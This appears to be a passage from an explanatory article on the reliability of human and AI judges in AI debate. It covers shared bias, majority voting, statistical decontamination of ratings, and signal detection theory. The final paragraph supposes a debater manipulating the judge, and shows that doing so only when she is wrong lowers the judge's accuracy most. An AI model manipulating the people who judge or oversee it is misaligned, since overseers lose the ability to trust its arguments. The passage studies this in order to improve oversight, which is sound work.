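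Adding judges removes only the errors that differ between them. If every judge has the same bias B and their remaining errors are independent with variance s², the mean squared error of the average of n ratings is

B² + s²/n.

With B = 10 and s = 20, the error is 500 for one judge, 140 for ten and 104 for a hundred. It can never fall below 100, because averaging does not remove the upward bias of 10 points that the judges share.

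Votes can do worse than that. In the detective-story experiment, the share of judges who found the culprit varied greatly between the four stories. The other columns show how often a majority would be right if each judge of a story had that chance of being right, independently of the others.

| Individual judges who were right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 81% | 94% |
| 66% | 73% | 87% |
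| 51% | 51% | 53% |
| 29% | 20% | 7% |

In the last story, most people drew the same wrong conclusion, so a larger jury would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict. Across the stories, individual judges were right 54.5% of the time on average, and juries of 11 would be right about 60% of the time. Judges with different backgrounds could help if what misleads one group doesn't mislead another. If half the judges overrate Alice by 10 points and the other half underrate her by 10, their average rating is correct.

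Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion with debates, and only voting clearly improved people's accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests why discussion can make AI judges less reliable. A judge with a forceful style may win over others who had judged more accurately, and an early argument may anchor the rest of the discussion. Either would turn one judge's error into a shared one, which a vote can't remove. UK AISI lists pooled ratings, confidence weighting and discussion among raters as open questions for AI training.

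### Correcting the judges statistically

Researchers can adjust a group's ratings afterwards if they know the direction and size of the average bias. The judges don't have to notice the bias, want to correct it or have any control over it. Researchers can estimate the bias from many judgments, which nobody can do by examining a single impression.

Mozer and colleagues (2011), in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, applied this idea to the influence of a person's recent ratings on the next one. Suppose that a fifth of the distance between the previous rating and 50 carries over. After giving a film 90, a rater whose impression of the next film is 60 will then give it

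60 + 0.2 × (90 − 50) = 68.

Someone who knew the rule could subtract the 8 points. The procedure estimates both the rule and the original impressions from the sequence of ratings, without using the right answers. Mozer and colleagues tested it on judgments of the gap between two dots, the appeal of a film from its advertisement, and the morality of an action, and report significant improvements in the recovered impressions. The dots are the easiest case to interpret because the gap can be measured with a ruler.

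The same approach might help with people who judge many AI debates in a row, but it has not been tried on them.

Before adjusting a judge's verdicts, researchers need to know whether he leans towards one side or can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Signal detection theory separates these problems. It treats the judge's impression of Alice's case as a number that tends to be higher when she is right but varies from debate to debate. He picks Alice when the number passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the difference between his average impression when she is right and his average when she is wrong, in standard deviations. Response bias describes where he puts the threshold.

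Let H be the proportion of debates in which he picks Alice when she is right, and F the proportion in which he picks her when she is wrong. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F),

response bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A negative c means he leans towards Alice. Suppose two people, Maria and Tom, each judge 200 debates, and Alice is right in half of them.

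| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Tom | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

Maria and Tom are equally accurate. Maria is better at telling right from wrong, but she loses that advantage by favouring Alice. If she gives ratings, researchers can require a higher rating before counting it as a vote for Alice. With the threshold in the middle, her accuracy would rise to about 74%. Tom has no leaning to remove, so he would need better evidence or more skill to become more accurate.

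Applying the theory to judges of AI debates is still a proposal, but the detective-story results allow a rough calculation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker in 63% of the debates where the first speaker was right and 59% of those where the first speaker was wrong, which gives a sensitivity of 0.10 and a response bias of −0.28. Because the judges could hardly tell the sides apart, removing their preference for the first speaker would leave their accuracy at about 52%. The calculation assumes that the stories were equally hard, which they may not have been.

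Manipulation can cause either problem. Suppose it raises Tom's impression of Alice's case by half a standard deviation. If she manipulates him in every debate, all his impressions rise equally, and he can restore his accuracy to 70% by raising his threshold by the same amount. If she manipulates him only when she is wrong, her bad cases look more like her good ones. His sensitivity falls from 1.05 to 0.55, and even the best threshold gives an accuracy of only 61%.
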